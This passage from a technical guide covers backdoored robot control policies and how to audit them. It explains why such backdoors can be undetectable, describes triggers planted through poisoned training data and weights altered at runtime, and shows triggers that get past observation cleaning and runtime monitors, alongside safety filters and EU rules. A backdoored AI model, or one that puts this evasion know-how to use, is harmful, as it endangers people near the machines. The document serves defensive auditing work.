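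The proof covers any classifier when the auditor can only query the model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, like those that protect software downloads, so the auditor would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the auditor has limited computing power, and most cryptographers accept both. Under those assumptions, the auditor can't find any input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, even by querying both, so comparing a suspect model with clean ones would not help.

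The proof is much narrower for an auditor who also has the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple models that use randomly chosen features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve particular mathematical problems. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for the deep networks that developers normally train, let alone for a VLA.

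Auditors still have reason to search despite both proofs, because the backdoors in the earlier sections come from ordinary training on poisoned material, and searches have found many backdoors of that kind. Physical triggers are also easier to find than signatures. A signature must match bit for bit, while a camera sees a sticker from changing angles and in changing light. A backdoor that reacts to the sticker in all those views must react to many different images, and an auditor needs to find only one of them.

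The proofs also apply only to inspection of the finished model, so they don't affect other defences. A team that trains the policy itself and generates its own random numbers prevents an outsider from tampering with those numbers. A safety filter that stops the gripper from opening above a person works whether or not anyone has found the trigger. But the proofs do rule out a general certificate, based on behavioural testing alone, that a policy contains no backdoor. An auditor can certify only which inputs the search covered, how many trials it ran and how often it found triggers that a colleague had planted.

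## Deciding whether to deploy, and limiting an undetected trigger

Whoever approves a learned controller has to decide without knowing for certain whether it contains a backdoor. The decision depends on how likely it is that the audits missed one, and on how much damage the machine could do if they did.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose an approver puts the chance that a supplied policy has a backdoor at 1% before any audit. The audit catches 80% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 such policies, 100 have a backdoor, and the audit flags 80 of them and passes 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean policies and passes 9,405. Therefore

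$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{20}{20 + 9{,}405} = 0.21\%, \qquad P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{80}{80 + 495} = 13.9\%.$$

A policy that passes is about a fifth as likely to have a backdoor as it was before the test. A flagged policy is 14 times as likely to have one, but about six in seven flagged policies are still clean, so the team should investigate before accusing anyone.

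The 0.21% applies to the policy as a whole, not to each machine separately. If a company copies the policy to 1,000 robot arms, there is about one chance in 470 that all of them have the backdoor, and otherwise none of them do.

All three inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many policies on the market have a backdoor, so the approver has to estimate the 1% from the policy's provenance. If a policy from an unknown account has a 10% chance of a backdoor before the audit, a pass lowers that only to 2.3%, which is more than twice the risk of an unaudited policy that started at 1%.

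The catch rate is even harder to know. The table varies the catch rate while keeping the 1% starting point and the 5% false-alarm rate fixed.

| Backdoors the audit catches | Chance of a backdoor after a pass | Chance of a backdoor after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 0.21% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.00% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the audit flags backdoored and clean policies equally often, so its result is uninformative. Researchers measure catch rates on triggers they planted themselves, but an attacker can use a different kind. *TMT* compares monitors for VLAs on three attacks. One monitor, *TrustVLA*, detected 100% of triggered runs when the attack disrupted the whole task, 18% when it sent the robot after a different goal, and 0.4% when it opened the gripper. On the second attack, the monitor raised alarms more often in normal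 runs (51%) than in triggered ones. These figures are for detecting triggered runs, whereas a pre-deployment audit tries to detect backdoored policies, but the audit's catch rate may depend just as heavily on the kind of attack.

A second audit helps only if it can catch backdoors the first one missed. Passing two equally good audits lowers the risk to 0.045% if they are independent, but leaves it at about 0.2% if they miss the same backdoors. Two trigger searches that both look for small patches in images would probably share their misses, so checking the data and then searching the policy is a better combination. Adding more detectors of the same general type may help little. In the gripper test, each of the ten methods compared with TMT missed at least 74% of the triggered runs. Even if their misses were unrelated, all ten together would still miss about 31% of those runs.

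### Limiting what any policy can do

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action before the machine carries it out. It works with a *fallback controller*, a simple program that brings the machine to a safe state, for example by braking. Engineers first work out the set of situations, S, from which the fallback controller always succeeds. At each step, the filter then applies this rule:

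$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if every situation that could follow lies in } S \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here π(s) is the policy's action and b(s) is the fallback controller's. The machine starts in S, and neither a permitted action nor a fallback action can take it out of S. This argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it also holds for a backdoored policy.

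The fallback controller can be much less capable than the policy. A program that brakes in a straight line needs only a few lines of code and some well-understood physics, so engineers can verify it in a way they can't verify a large neural network. But the guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed, if a sensor misses an obstacle, or if S leaves out a kind of harm.

The filter also has to be separate from the policy. It should have its own processor, sensors and means of cutting power to the motors, and the policy's software should not be able to change its settings. The separation should extend to suppliers. If the filter finds obstacles with the same pretrained image encoder that the policy uses, one trigger might disable both. If the policy's supplier also provides the simulator used to test the filter, a tampered simulator could hide a weakness in the filter.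 At the Fadhili gas plant, the existing safety functions stayed in force after Yokogawa connected its learned agents, which is the right arrangement as long as the agents cannot alter those functions.

### Two planted behaviours

In the Daze experiment, a piece of foam made a small robot accelerate into another at a junction. Suppose a car has the same backdoor. It is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from the path of a crossing vehicle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

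$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ metres},$$

where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it can still stop in time. The policy now commands half a second of acceleration at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then be travelling at 11.5 metres per second with 9.6 metres left, but it would need 13.2 metres to stop. The filter rejects the command and brakes. It doesn't have to recognise the foam, but it must detect the other vehicle, preferably with a radar that the policy does not use.

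The second case is the arm that learned to lock in one position from Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes. Every joint angle is within its limits and the speed is zero, so a joint-limit check passes every command. But if the arm is holding a heavy casting above a worker, the danger grows with time, because the gripper may overheat or lose air pressure. An emergency stop would also leave the load in the air. The arm needs a timer that detects when it has stopped making progress with a load, and a fallback controller that lowers the load onto a clear surface.

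| Planted behaviour | Simple check | Result | Rule that addresses the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at a junction | Can the car still stop in time? | Blocked | The same check, with separate sensors |
| Freeze while holding a load | Joint and speed limits | Passes | Lower the load after a set time without progress |
| Open the gripper in mid-air | Joint and speed limits | Passes | Open only when a force sensor shows that something supports the load |
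| Deliver the wrong object | Collision and force limits | Passes | Compare the object's barcode with the work order |

Opening the gripper is a normal part of the arm's job, so the filter cannot simply forbid it. The filter's rules, shown in the last column, protect only against dangers that somebody thought of.

To test these protections without finding a trigger, a team can temporarily replace the policy with a program that issues harmful commands, such as freezing, opening the gripper or moving at full speed, and check whether the filter prevents the harm. The program should issue these commands when they would be most dangerous, since in Kalra and colleagues' driving tests triggers timed this way did far more damage than randomly timed ones.

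A cautious filter interrupts harmless work, and operators may be tempted to switch it off. An attacker who knows the trigger could also halt production by repeatedly forcing the machine into its fallback. The team should therefore log every intervention. If most interventions happen near the same object, that object may be a trigger that the earlier search missed.

### Cleaning the observations

Another way to limit an unknown trigger is to remove it before it reaches the policy. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that collects observations in an environment known to be free of triggers and calculates how their values vary together. The combinations that normally occur form a *safe subspace*. In operation, the method projects each new observation onto this subspace, which removes anything outside it.

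Suppose an observation has three numbers: the arm's height, the force on the gripper, and a spare channel that always reads 0. If the trigger sets the spare channel to 5, the projection resets it to 0 and the policy acts normally.

The method comes with a proof. With enough clean observations, the cleaned policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible, even when the attacker uses the trigger. The number of clean interactions needed is of the order of

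$$\frac{D}{(1 - \gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2},$$

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. For γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. Far fewer observations can be enough in practice. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of controllers for mobile-phone networks, reports using 2,048 clean observations by default and recovering fully with as few as eight.

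Both studies assume that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't. In the three-number example, a certain height and a certain force might each be normal but never occur together. A trigger that combines them would pass through the cleaning unchanged.

Vyas and colleagues tested this objection on the Atari game Breakout in 2024. When the trigger was a white square in the corner of the screen, the cleaning method removed it and restored the policy's performance. When the trigger was a missing brick in the game's wall, the policy kept failing, even after they gave the method more clean observations or changed the size of the safe subspace. Normal play could not produce a gap in that place, but the picture still looked like Breakout. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the policy.

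### Monitoring the policy in operation

Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the trigger inside the neural network. They used the policy that crosses a grid while avoiding lava, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. Their monitor recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, excluding the highest and lowest 2% of values. In operation, it counts the values outside these ranges and flags the episode if there are too many.

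The monitor detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. This was the best result from 720 combinations of nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds. Identifying the best combination required testing on episodes with a trigger, which a buyer would not have. The percentages also count whole episodes, so they do not show whether the alarm comes before the policy steps into the lava.

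Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a human operator. If an arm empties a bin every five minutes around the clock, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean about nine unnecessary handovers a day.

The doctoral thesis *Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) develops this idea into a real-time monitor called Neural Watchdog. The thesis tests it only on benchmarks such as the lava grid and Atari games, so there is no evidence yet that it works on a physical machine. The thesis also describes an attack that alters a clean policy's weights in memory while the policy is running. Checking the model file before installation would not reveal this attack, but a separate safety filter would still limit what the altered policy could do.

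For VLAs, *TMT* gives results from a monitor trained on normal runs of three simulated tasks and tested on seven others.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Average delay, in policy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Pursues a different goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 |

The detection delay covers only runs in which the monitor detected the trigger. It matters most for the gripper, because a part dropped from one metre lands in less than half a second. An alarm several decisions later could help the investigation but would not protect anyone standing underneath.

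TMT's monitor checks both the data entering the network and how that data changes between two of the network's layers. It selects those layers only after the input check has flagged a suspicious run and the monitor's own scores have confirmed an attack. On its own, the input check detected only 15.2% of the gripper attacks on new tasks. On a real arm, the complete monitor detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms in 60 normal ones. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5%.

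Both of these monitors need access to the network's internals. *PolicyGuard* describes a monitor for buyers who don't have that access. At each step, it estimates how uncertain the policy's behaviour is, using only what has happened so far. Chen and colleagues can also change the policy's behaviour during operation without retraining it, but only after a search has found the trigger.

Runtime monitors are a useful additional warning, especially when damage develops slowly, as in a cooling system, but they do not replace a safety filter.

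### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which would include a fallback controller. It does not specify which tests to run or how many poisoned episodes those tests must be able to detect. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

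According to RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, developers must have suitable practices for managing their training data, covering how they collected it and where it came from. The inventory described earlier would supply much of this information. Davenport (2025), convenor of the European standards group on data, adds in the presentation *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. A delivery with six poisoned episodes among 2,000 could probably meet both criteria, so meeting them cannot replace a check for deliberate tampering.

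These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It also changed how they will apply to machinery.

| Kind of controller | How Articles 10 and 15 will apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
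| High-risk systems in products such as lifts and medical devices | Directly, with possible exceptions where product law gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems in machinery, including industrial robots | Through new requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles and civil aircraft | Lawmakers must take them into account when they write sector rules | Depends on those rules |

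Only some learned controllers are high-risk systems. The European Union defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software meant only to save energy can therefore still qualify if its failure would be dangerous. A system on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so an approver may encounter older controllers that never had to meet the rules.

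The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, but the requirements based on Articles 10 and 15 may arrive up to 18 months later. *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, a guide from the industrial supplier Phoenix Contact, highlights the Regulation's new section called "Protection against corruption". That section clearly matters for tampering with a finished machine, but it is less clear how far it extends to demonstrations recorded a year earlier. A European Parliament summary lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that need third-party assessment. A manufacturer whose policy stops learning before delivery should get legal advice on whether the policy falls in this category.

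UN Regulation No. 155 gives carmakers binding cybersecurity duties, including managing risks from suppliers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles that also covers training data. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning, including how applicants should manage their data. Under the 2026 regulation, the duty to consider the AI Act's requirements applies to more parts of aviation law. Following these rules and guidance does not replace a technical judgement about the particular controller.

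### The approval record

The approver should ask for a short record that another engineer can check. Each row of the table pairs a piece of evidence with a finding that should stop deployment until somebody resolves it.

| Evidence to demand | Finding that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| An inventory of every dataset, simulator, pretrained model and software library, with versions and the people who could change them | Nobody can identify the version or supplier of an important part |
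| Hash and signature checks, including one on the exact policy file to be installed | A mismatch that nobody can explain |
| The data checks, with the number of episodes opened and the faults found | The same unusual word, object or sensor value repeatedly accompanies a harmful action |
| The trigger search, with the kinds of trigger tried, the number of trials and the results on planted test triggers | A repeatable failure that clean comparison policies do not share |
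| A list of dangerous actions and the protection against each, tested with deliberately harmful commands | A serious danger with no working protection that is independent of the policy |
| Tests of the fallback controller under load, at full speed and with a failed sensor | A normal operating situation from which it cannot reach a safe state |
| The runtime monitor's catch rate, false-alarm rate and delay, if the safety case relies on it | An alarm that would come too late for the fallback to prevent harm |

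Some findings only weaken the evidence. For example, if the search missed the planted test triggers, the approver should ignore its passing result and return to the earlier risk estimate. That risk may be acceptable for a cooling system with a separate thermostat that can take over, but not for an arm that lifts heavy parts over people.

The record should also name the person who can withdraw the approval and the events that require a new approval. These events include new weights, a new supplier, a change to the safety filter, and any use of the machine near people or loads that the tests did not cover.
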